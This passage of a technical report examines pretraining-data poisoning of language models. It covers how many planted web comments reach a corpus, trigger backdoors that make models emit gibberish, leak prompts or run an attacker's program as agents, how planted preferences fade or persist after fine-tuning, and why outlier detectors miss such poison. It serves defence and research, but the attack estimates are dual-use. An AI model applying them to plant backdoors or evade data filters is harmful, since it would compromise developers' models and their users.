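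How much Wikipedia matters depends on the corpus. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* multiplied the 6.5% by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the original OLMo training data, and concluded that edits to Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of a corpus. In the Olmo 3 data pool, Wikipedia and Wikibooks are only about 0.04% of the tokens, so the same edits would amount to about 0.003%, which is still roughly 400,000 documents (own calculations).

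### The path of a web comment

Most of a modern corpus comes from ordinary websites, and many of them let visitors post comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training corpus, using a method they call HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page takes comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{extraction keeps the comment}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.13\%.$$

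To estimate the first probability, they searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for comment sections. They replaced existing comments with planted ones in saved copies of pages, without posting anything on real sites, and then ran Olmo 3's extraction and filtering software on the altered copies. The table shows each filtering step separately, and I calculated the last column.

| Step | Pages that pass it | Share of all crawled pages left |
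|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Nearly 97% of pages drop out at the first step because they have no comments. An attacker can't plant a comment on those pages and loses little by skipping them. Among pages that take comments, the inclusion rate is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. At that rate, one planted comment in 25 would reach the corpus, compared with roughly one attempt in 740 across all crawled pages. For English pages, the rate may be closer to 10% because the language filters would remove few of them (own calculations, assuming the other rates stay the same).

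Other details make 4% look too high. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) had forms that accepted posts without an account. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that a site may have defences that a saved page doesn't show. Moderators delete comments, and any deleted before the next crawl never reach a developer. HALFLIFE also has no factor for the chance that the crawler returns after the comment appears.

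A comment seems to affect survival less than the page around it does. Pages with their natural comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. In a separate test, several rounds of rewording didn't significantly improve survival. This may be because the filters score whole documents, and a few dozen words barely change the score of a long article. Deduplication had no effect on survival, probably because the articles around the comments differ. However, Graf and colleagues tested only whole-document deduplication. Olmo 3's developers also remove long passages that recur across pages, which might catch a campaign that posts the same long comment everywhere.

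Graf and colleagues argue that 0.13% is a lot by comparing it with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of documents in the Olmo 3 pool, but the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's share is measured after it. Reaching 0.13% would also take a planted comment on every crawled page that accepts comments. That is about 8.6 billion of the 252.6 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers started with, many of them repeat visits to the same page (own calculation). An assessor should use the 0.13% as a success rate per attempt and estimate the number of attempts from the attacker's resources.

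### Other pipelines and other routes

The 71.9% depends heavily on the extraction software. Olmo 3's developers used Resiliparse, which let through 22.8% of the page-clutter passages in a benchmark of extraction programs, *WCXB* (2026). Its competitor Trafilatura let through 6.6%. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a large corpus built with Trafilatura, which has a documented setting for whether to extract comments along with the main text. With comments switched off, the second factor in HALFLIFE would fall close to zero. This is probably the easiest defence against planted comments, although it also discards useful discussion on many pages.

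Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl data, even though anyone can pay to place text on other people's sites this way. About 93% of the slots were empty because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl doesn't do. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text doesn't become part of the page, and the little text that did appear came from the advertising platforms, not the advertisers. They left out sponsored articles, which could well enter the corpus because a site publishes them as its own text.

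Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages to improve them, and the effect on poison varies widely by type. Graf and colleagues planted four types in pages that had already passed the filters, then had a small OpenAI model paraphrase each page paragraph by paragraph.

| What the planted text was meant to teach | What they looked for after rewriting | Pages where it remained |
|---|---|---|
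| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Preferring one company to another | The claim | 65.3% |

For the harmful requests, the unsafe answer remained in 70% of pages, but mostly without the trigger meant to control it. Rewriting removes text that looks like ordinary noise and keeps text that makes a readable point, so it protects well against the gibberish backdoor but poorly against a campaign of false claims. If a developer generates several versions of each page, a claim that survives rewriting could appear in the corpus more often than the attacker posted it.

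Rewriting also doesn't reach every page. The pipeline behind *ReScraper* (2026) rewrites 30% of pages, leaves 27% unchanged, cuts some passages from 19% and removes 25% entirely. Those shares are for ordinary web pages, so they don't show how many poisoned pages would be left unchanged.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that an audit found articles from a real campaign, the pro-Russian Pravda network, in Common Crawl, along with material from the pro-Chinese network Glassbridge. The campaign's pages therefore passed the crawling step, as HALFLIFE assumes planted pages will. But most crawled pages never reach a finished corpus. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that its developers blocked the Pravda network and knew of no earlier language model whose makers had filtered the training data for Russian state propaganda.

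### How many comments equal 250 documents

Graf and colleagues combine their inclusion rate with the 250-document threshold from the gibberish experiments. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 crawled pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a corpus. If only pages that take comments are counted, the attacker would need about 6,300 comments (own calculations). Graf and colleagues conclude that an attacker could do this with automated posting.

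That conclusion assumes that a page with one planted comment affects a model as much as one of the documents used to establish the threshold. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. If the number of tokens matters rather than the number of documents, an attacker would need 8,400 comments in the finished corpus to match the 420,000 tokens in 250 of those documents. At an inclusion rate of 4%, that means placing about 210,000 comments (own calculations). This estimate is 34 times the one based on documents, and no experiment has established which is more accurate.

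The comparison is also weak because the threshold applies to gibberish after a trigger, while the inclusion rate comes from short, fluent questions and answers. Long strings of gibberish might fail the filters much more often, and fluent comments don't create a gibberish backdoor. The preference experiment by the same researchers is a better comparison for a claim about two companies. In that experiment, 520,000 tokens, equal to about 10,000 comments, shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter base model by 11 points, and fine-tuning then removed most of the shift.

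### What survived in 2024

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* was the first study to poison pretraining data and then test whether the effects persisted in the finished assistant. Its models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the data in a full OLMo run. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of the four planted behaviours survived post-training.

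Gibberish was the most durable planted behaviour. After post-training, some models produced it on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, while their answers to other prompts looked normal. A second backdoor made models repeat confidential text from the prompt. Poisoned models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a well-known hand-written attack, and leaking was the only planted behaviour that clearly became stronger with model size. Planted preferences and false factual comparisons, which need no trigger, also survived.

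The fourth backdoor was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, but it didn't consistently raise the rate of unsafe answers. The trigger still changed the models' behavior, often making their answers incoherent. Safety training may have overwritten the planted compliance, or the models may have had too little pretraining to produce coherent harmful answers. This result alone is not good evidence that safety training would remove such a backdoor from a more capable model.

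When the researchers also lowered the dose for the gibberish backdoor, it clearly survived at 0.001%, or about 1 million poison tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or about 100,000 (own calculation). The 420,000 tokens that were enough to backdoor a base model in the later experiments fall between these doses. Souly and colleagues didn't put their gibberish models through post-training, so nobody knows whether the effect of 250 documents would have survived it.

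### A preference that faded

In their preference experiment, Graf and colleagues directly measured how much of the poisoning's effect fine-tuning removes. They fine-tuned each poisoned model on clean chat and safety examples from the Olmo project, then repeated the comparison between rival companies. The table gives the shift in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size, and the fraction of that shift that remained after fine-tuning. The fractions are this report's own calculations.

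| Model size | Shift before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison | Shift after | Retained at 0.1% | Retained at 0.01% | Retained at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% | 58% | 60% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% | 33% | 66% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% | 19% | 65% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% | 15% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% | 18% | 21% |

At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept under 15%. The share kept also fell with model size at lower doses, although the largest model kept around 20% of a smaller initial shift. After fine-tuning, a hundredfold difference in dose hardly changed the largest model's shift, which stayed between 2.3 and 3.3 points.

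Shifts this small are hard to distinguish from zero because each score averages 60 test questions, so a change on one question moves it by 1.7 points (own calculation). The poison's format also mattered. When the planted text had no question-and-answer labels, like most real comments, the 709-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models ended at +0.1 and −0.3. On this evidence, a comment campaign against a model of that size would leave almost no visible preference in the finished assistant.

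### A backdoor that grew

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) reports nearly the opposite. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used clean data to train the models as agents that issue commands on a computer, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

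They tested two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that could occur in a user's request, such as a file path containing a particular company's name. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. They ran the finished agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts per trigger and counted a prompt as a success if any attempt contained the attacker's command.

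| Model size | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 attempts | Range over three training runs | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

Counting any success in 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who needs only one, but the result can be mistaken for the risk of a single attempt. For the largest model, the risk per attempt was about 51% with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare string. The successes clustered on certain prompts. If every attempt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on about 44% of prompts (own calculation), but the measured figure was 10.5%. An auditor therefore learns more from trying many different prompts than from repeating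 one.

The controls leave little doubt that the poison caused the behaviour. Clean models never produced the attacker's command, even on prompts with a trigger. After post-training, poisoned models never produced it on 300 standard command-line tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed. Standard tests would not have revealed the poisoning. Average benchmark scores after pretraining were 58.5% for the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models and 58.3% for the clean one, and after all the post-training, the poisoned models were about as good as clean ones at ordinary command-line tasks.

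Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from differences in the prompts rather than the triggers. Prompts with the ordinary trigger asked the agent to set something up, which gave it a natural reason to download and run a program. Prompts with the rare string asked for unrelated tasks, and the researchers deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. The controls also don't include the same set-up requests with an unrelated file path, so they don't show how precisely the ordinary trigger confines the behaviour.

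How the poison was written mattered even more than model size. With another kind of poison at the same dose, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare string. The poison share alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether an attack of this kind will survive.

Evidence from lower doses is thin because each result comes from a single training run. The 4-billion-parameter model responded to the rare string on 0.8% of prompts with 50,000 poisoned documents and on 1.4% with 2,500. The difference is presumably noise, since fewer poisoned documents shouldn't strengthen the backdoor. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents in a smaller corpus reached 20.8%, about five times the average for that model size in the main experiment, with roughly a tenth of the poison (own calculation). The 1.4% result suggests that a trace of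 the backdoor can survive at a poisoned share of 0.0005%, since the same tasks without the trigger gave 0%, but it can't establish a threshold.

All five runs with 250 documents gave 0%. The documents were short, about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in base models (own calculations), yet the agent backdoor was far weaker.

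### Why scale helped one effect and hurt the other

Model size alone can't explain the difference, because the two experiments overlap between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning removed most of the planted preference from models in that range, while the agent backdoor became much stronger between 0.6 and 1.7 billion. The dose doesn't explain it either. In the preference experiment, the corpus grew with the model, so at a share of 0.1% the largest model saw 20 times as much poison as the smallest but kept less of its effect. The agents all saw the same amount of poison. The gap also isn't just a result of counting any success in 32 attempts, because the success rate for single attempts rose even more steeply.

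Part of the difference comes from the starting point. The base models already expressed the planted preference fully, so fine-tuning could do little except weaken it, but they had not yet been trained to act as agents. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 30.2% after pretraining, with the three runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training and reinforcement learning hardly changed it. Clean fine-tuning taught the models to issue commands, which the backdoor required.

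The most plausible explanation for the rest is competition from post-training data. Chat examples teach a model how to answer ordinary questions, which probably affects how it compares two companies, and larger models may apply that training more widely. But if a trigger never appears in post-training, no clean example shows an agent how to respond to it, so nothing directly corrects the planted response. This explanation applies the idea of local share to post-training instead of pretraining. It also fits the 2024 backdoor results, in which the backdoor that failed was the one that had to overcome the many refusals of harmful requests in safety training.

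The 2024 study doesn't fit this pattern, because its planted preferences survived post-training in models as large as 7 billion parameters. If the researchers divided the poison evenly among their 100 comparisons, each got about 1 million tokens, compared with 52 million for a single pair of companies in the largest run by Graf and colleagues (own calculation). So a smaller dose per claim lasted through post-training in larger models. The fine-tuning data and the poison also differed between the studies, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. In the run with 52 million tokens, each of the 40 planted texts appeared about 26,000 times (own calculation), which may have taught the model those texts more than the opinion behind them.

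*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* hypothesizes that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through post-training. That would fit both studies if it applied only to rare associations, since a preference between two well-known companies isn't a rare association. A direct test would put both kinds of poison into the same models and give them the same post-training.

### Hidden or gone

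A planted preference may remain inside a model after it stops appearing in the model's answers. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to information that post-training doesn't reward a model for using. In small artificial worlds where they knew what the model had learned, post-training mostly left the information readable from the model's internal state. The model either stopped using it for its decisions or represented it more faintly. They found similar signs in open language models.

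Traces of individual documents also survive post-training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured statistical signs that an OLMo 2 model had trained on a particular document. About nine-tenths of the raw effect remained after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, even for documents the model had seen only once. A trace can be detectable without changing the model's answers, so this doesn't contradict the preference results. It suggests that post-training mostly changes how a model uses what it learned in pretraining and removes little of it.

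If so, later changes to a model could bring a faded behaviour back. Graf and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models only in the chat format used for fine-tuning, and they didn't fine-tune the models again for a new purpose, as business customers often do. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that such tests matter. Its models were pretrained with varying amounts of post-training data mixed in. They all performed about equally well on that data right after post-training, but after further training on chemistry text, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less of the post-training data.

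*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) likewise cites earlier studies in which it was harder for post-training to remove behaviours learned in pretraining than the other way round. These studies mostly concern data that developers chose themselves, so applying them to poison is a guess. But they are a reason not to treat a low score immediately after fine-tuning as proof that the poison is gone.

Developers could best estimate how much poison survives in their own models by running a test that *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* proposes, in which they plant harmless backdoors at several doses in their large training runs and check which still work at the end. This would measure persistence with their actual data, model size and post-training. It would also cover the switch to higher-quality text that many developers make late in pretraining, whose effect on poison nobody has measured.

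## Test coordination against matched noise, with a worked assessment

A developer can use a harmless test backdoor to measure how much planted text survives training, but not how much of its effect comes from coordination. That requires a third training run, in addition to the clean and poisoned ones, which includes the same planted documents with whatever they have in common scrambled.

For a trigger backdoor, the experimenter gives every document its own phrase in place of the shared trigger. The gibberish, the document lengths and the positions in the training order stay the same, but no two documents teach the same association. For a planted claim, the experimenter reverses the claim in a random half of the documents. If $Y$ is any measurement on the finished model, the total change splits into two parts:

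$$Y_{\text{planted}} - Y_{\text{clean}} = \underbrace{(Y_{\text{planted}} - Y_{\text{scrambled}})}_{\text{coordination}} + \underbrace{(Y_{\text{scrambled}} - Y_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{extra text of this kind}}$$

Shuffling every word would be a worse control because it would also make fluent comments incoherent. A model can distinguish incoherent text from fluent text and treat it differently, so the comparison would mix the effects of coordination and fluency.

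Average loss on clean text should be almost the same in all three models when the dose is small, so it mainly checks that the runs are comparable. Prompts with the trigger measure the planted behaviour, and prompts with similar or entirely new phrases show whether the model learned a broader pattern, such as "odd phrases come before gibberish". If the scrambled model also writes gibberish after the trigger, the shared phrase mattered less than the type of document.

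Two searches of arXiv found no study that trained a scrambled arm for a trigger backdoor. Souly and colleagues compare a poisoned model's output with and without the trigger, and Graf and colleagues compare poisoned models with clean ones. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* uses both controls and also replaces the trigger with a neutral identifier in the same surrounding text. These comparisons are good evidence that the planted documents caused the behaviour, but they don't show how much effect a similar amount of uncoordinated text would have had. For an exact trigger phrase, it would probably have had almost none. The effect is harder to guess for a claim about aircraft makers, because mentioning one maker more often might be enough to shift a model's answers.

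### The nearest existing controls

For false statements, Krestnikov's comparison of scattered and consistent errors comes closest to a matched-noise test. Half of the training solutions were wrong in both cases. Averaged over four seeds, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of 500 test problems after training with scattered errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones. Because the error rate was the same, the 17-point gap reflects the structure of the errors. However, no campaign would reach a 50% share across a web corpus.

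Krestnikov's work also shows how this design can mislead. An earlier version compared the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer. The right answer was more probable in 47% of these comparisons with one false rule and in 79% with two, but its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. With two false rules, the remaining probability was split among more wrong answers, so each one got less. Scrambling a claim can have the same effect, so the experimenter should score every model against the same full list of possible answers.

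Another flaw appeared in one of Krestnikov's later experiments, where two conditions ended up with different problems because the random errors used up numbers from the sequence that also generated the problems. An experimenter can easily avoid this by writing the planted documents first, then scrambling a copy using a separate random sequence.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a nearly matched control in their fine-tuning study, *Phantom Transfer*. They fine-tuned some models on ordinary-looking answers that carried a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, and others on similar answers without one. Models trained on the control answers almost never named the target as their favourite. But in the main experiments every answer in the poisoned dataset came from the poisoned source, so we can infer little from the result about a few thousand poisoned documents in a web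 crawl.

Something like a scrambled arm already exists on the web. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers text and code with deliberate mistakes. They checked 322 of its documents by hand and found defects in 68%. They also found 14 of its documents in Common Crawl. The operator's aim is hostile, but if the mistakes push a model in many different directions, the output will act more like ordinary noise than like coordinated poisoning. The researchers didn't train a model on the output, so its effect is unknown.

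### Separating the count from the share

An experimenter can separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of training tokens by training one model size on corpora of very different lengths. The table gives that share for a grid of such experiments, assuming poisoned documents as long as those Souly and colleagues used (own calculation).

| Planted documents | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
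|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.00042% | 0.000042% | 0.0000042% |
| 250 | 0.0042% | 0.00042% | 0.000042% |
| 2,500 | 0.042% | 0.0042% | 0.00042% |

If success depends on the number of planted documents, results will be constant along each row. If it depends on their share of the corpus, runs with equal percentages will match, such as 25 documents in the smallest corpus and 2,500 in the largest. The grid requires 63 models, compared with the 72 that Souly and colleagues trained. This covers planted and scrambled versions of every cell and one clean model per corpus, each trained with three seeds. Training a 600-million-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take less than a fifth of the computing power of each of their 13-billion-parameter runs (own calculations).

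A grid like this is necessary because the number of poisoned examples doesn't always determine their effect. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000, which is 40% of the data in both cases. This test had no trigger, so ordinary answers presumably competed with the poisoned ones, consistent with an effect that depends on local share. The test covered only a twofold range of dataset sizes, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

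The same experiments show why the poison and noise arms must contain the same kind of text. After training on 5,000 poisoned answers, the model named the target more than half the time if the answers were to open-ended questions, but less than 20% of the time if they were to moderately open-ended ones. If an experimenter used fluent answers as the poison and random tokens as the noise, the models would differ for many reasons besides coordination.

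Putting several experiments into one model requires fewer training runs. Each *Gaperon* model contains two planted triggers, one for French and one for German. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes many experiments, including one on poisoning, sharing a single pretraining run. An experimenter could plant ten unrelated triggers at different doses and scramble ten more. However, a model that has learned several gibberish phrases may start to treat any strange phrase the same way, so at least one run with a single trigger is needed to check for this interference.

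### Enough prompts and enough models

Suppose a model shows the planted behaviour on none of $n$ independent prompts. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 1,000 prompts produce no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents in a million uses of the trigger. Lowering that upper limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 prompts with no incidents. The limit applies only to the kind of prompt tested, so testing even a million clean prompts doesn't measure how the model behaves after a trigger.

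Comparing two low rates takes even more prompts. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports rates of 0.8% and 1.4% for two low doses, or roughly 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. An experimenter would need around 4,700 prompts per model to reliably detect a true difference of that size (own calculations).

More prompts can't make up for too few training runs. With the ordinary trigger, three 1.7-billion-parameter agents that differed only in their random seeds ended between 24.4% and 83.5%. The margin of error from 1,000 prompts is about three percentage points, so nearly all of that variation came from training. Three runs can show that a large effect exists, but they give only a very rough estimate of its size. With this much variation, detecting a 20-point difference between planted and scrambled arms would take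 about 35 runs of each (own calculation). Testing a backdoor that works nearly always or nearly never takes far fewer runs.

An experimenter can also stop training too soon. The smallest model in the gibberish experiment showed no effect until about three-quarters of the way through training, and the agent backdoor became much stronger during clean fine-tuning. The final measurement should therefore come from the finished assistant or agent, with earlier checkpoints as supporting evidence.

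### What outlier detectors can and cannot find

A defender would rather find poisoned documents before training. Many detectors turn each document into a list of numbers, called a representation, and look for unusual representations. Activation clustering sorts the representations into groups and flags a small, separate group as suspicious. The spectral-signature method finds the direction in which the representations vary most and removes the documents furthest out along it.

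These methods need poison that is distinctive and fairly common. If a share ε of the documents lies a distance $\Delta$ from the rest, it adds variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ along that direction. To match the ordinary variance $\sigma^2$, the poison has to lie at a distance of roughly

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}.$$

That is about 4.5 standard deviations at a 5% share, but about 790 at a 0.00016% share (own calculation). Real documents are very unlikely to differ by 790 standard deviations.

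Experiments with images show that detection can fail quickly as classes become more imbalanced. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested activation clustering on handwritten digits while making one class much more common than the others. The method detected 61.8% of the poisoned images when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, 31.5% at 100 to 1, and 0.1% at 200 to 1, which is still far less uneven than a web corpus.

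Other detectors use the way a model learns. Zhao and Wressnegger's *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025) relies on image classifiers usually learning poisoned images more easily than clean ones. Removing the images that a deliberately backdoored model fitted best brought attack success below 2%. Their *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) tracks the model's uncertainty over many passes through the data. The main tests used poison shares of 10% in the first paper and 5% in the second. Pretraining often uses each document only once, which leaves little of a learning curve to track.

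Text evaluations from 2026 are mostly discouraging, even at high poison shares. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues tested four detectors based on representations, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, and report that the planted preference survived all of them. If the datasets were entirely poisoned, as in most of their experiments, the detectors had no clean majority to compare against. Their supervised classifier is more informative. After training on labelled examples of clean text and four kinds of poison, it identified the right category only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A single document therefore contained very little evidence, although thousands together might contain enough.

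*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested detectors on a mixture with about 2% poison and let each one flag 2% of the examples. Most configurations found no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, so it found roughly 38% of the poisoned examples (own calculation).

Filters based on perplexity can miss poison because they discard text that a model predicts poorly. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the poisoned examples were easier to predict than the clean ones. When limited to 5% false alarms, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one task and none in two others. In those two tasks, a randomly chosen poisoned example had lower perplexity than a clean one more than 90% of the time. Flagging unusually predictable text would have worked much better there, but on the web it would also remove a lot of well-written text.

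Standard quality filters have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues ran poisoned examples from three published attacks, along with their clean originals, through filters for web text and code. The survival rates of each poisoned set and its clean counterpart differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. The filters assessed form, and the poisoned examples had much the same form as the originals.

False alarms are another obstacle. In a corpus of 155 million documents, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean documents would raise about 7.75 million false alarms. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about one in 31,000 flagged documents would be poisoned (own calculation).

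Defenders have a better chance if they look for strings or claims that many documents share and few others contain. Records from outside the text also help. Poison Fountain writes new text for every request, so its documents have no fixed fingerprint, but Zhang and colleagues traced them using Common Crawl's records and web addresses posted on Reddit. Outlier detection can mislead after such a search, because most of the documents it finds may be poisoned, which would make the clean ones look unusual.

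### A worked assessment

A hypothetical corpus contains 10 trillion tokens, 3% of which are garbled text. Its owner finds 3,000 suspicious documents of 600 tokens each and wants to know whether to act before training. The calculations below are my own.

The documents contain 1.8 million tokens, or $1.8\times10^{-7}$ of the corpus. Even in the worst case, they would raise an ideal model's average loss on honest text by only about 0.00000018. The garbled text contains 300 billion tokens, about 167,000 times as many. The owner should therefore ignore the 3,000 documents when estimating average quality. Only a much larger number would change this decision, since it would take five million such documents to equal even 1% of the garbled text.

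Suppose the 3,000 documents share an odd string that appears in only 50 clean documents. Their local share is then 98% of the documents containing that string. They number 12 times the 250 documents that reliably planted a simple backdoor, and they contain about four times as many tokens. The owner should remove them before training. Even if the suspicion is wrong, the corpus loses almost nothing, because they make up only 0.000018% of it.

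The attack might not work. With batches of 2.1 million tokens, the documents would be about 1,600 training steps apart, compared with 500 in the largest gibberish experiment, and the model might forget more between them. It still makes sense to remove the documents, because doing so takes so little effort.

The decision depends on how many of the documents teach the same behaviour after the string. The string might be a harmless line from a forum template, followed by unrelated text. To check, the owner can read 300 of the documents, chosen at random. If none of them teaches a suspicious behaviour, the true proportion is probably below 1%, or 30 of the 3,000. That is well under the 100 documents that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor, so the owner could reasonably keep them all. Where the errors are subtle, people should do the reading rather than language models. When Zhang and colleagues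 asked six models to find defects in Poison Fountain's output, the models agreed with the human labels much less than the human annotators agreed with one another.

If the model has already been trained, the owner should compare its output with and without the string on 3,000 varied prompts. If there is no difference on any of them, the string probably changes the output on at most about 0.1% of prompts of that kind. Retraining makes sense only if the finished model shows a harmful behaviour that the owner can't remove more cheaply.

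**A shared claim.** Suppose instead that the 3,000 documents push a claim on a subject that two million clean documents also cover. They then make up only 0.15% of the documents on that subject. The owner should go ahead with training and shouldn't filter the whole subject, because that could remove many honest rebuttals. If payment records or shared ownership link the 3,000 documents to one party, deleting them is still sensible and takes little effort.

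This decision depends on how many of the two million clean documents address the same claim. If only 2,000 do, the local share is 60%, and the owner should remove the planted documents or add reliable text on the question. A small random sample is a poor way to estimate that number. If none of 1,000 sampled documents were relevant, the full set could still contain as many as 6,000 that are, and the local share could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. The owner should instead search for the claim's particular wording and read the matches.

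Evidence on planted preferences is a reason for some caution. This campaign has more than three times as many tokens as the smallest dose that shifted Graf and colleagues' largest base model, but its share of the corpus is about 56 times smaller than that dose's. Nobody has tested a combination of more tokens and a lower share, and a small replica can't settle the question. A replica at one-hundredth of the scale would have 20,000 clean documents on the subject. Adding all 3,000 planted documents would raise their local share to 13%, while adding only 30 would preserve the local share but might be too few to teach the model anything.

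The owner can instead test the finished model against an earlier one whose training data predates the campaign, although the two will differ in other ways. Sixty questions would give a margin of error of about 13 points for each model. Detecting a three-point shift would take about 4,400 questions per model. A shift of about that size remained after fine-tuning in the largest model Graf and colleagues tested. If the new model favours the claim by more than the owner will accept, the owner should remove the documents before the next training run, even at a local share of 0.15%.
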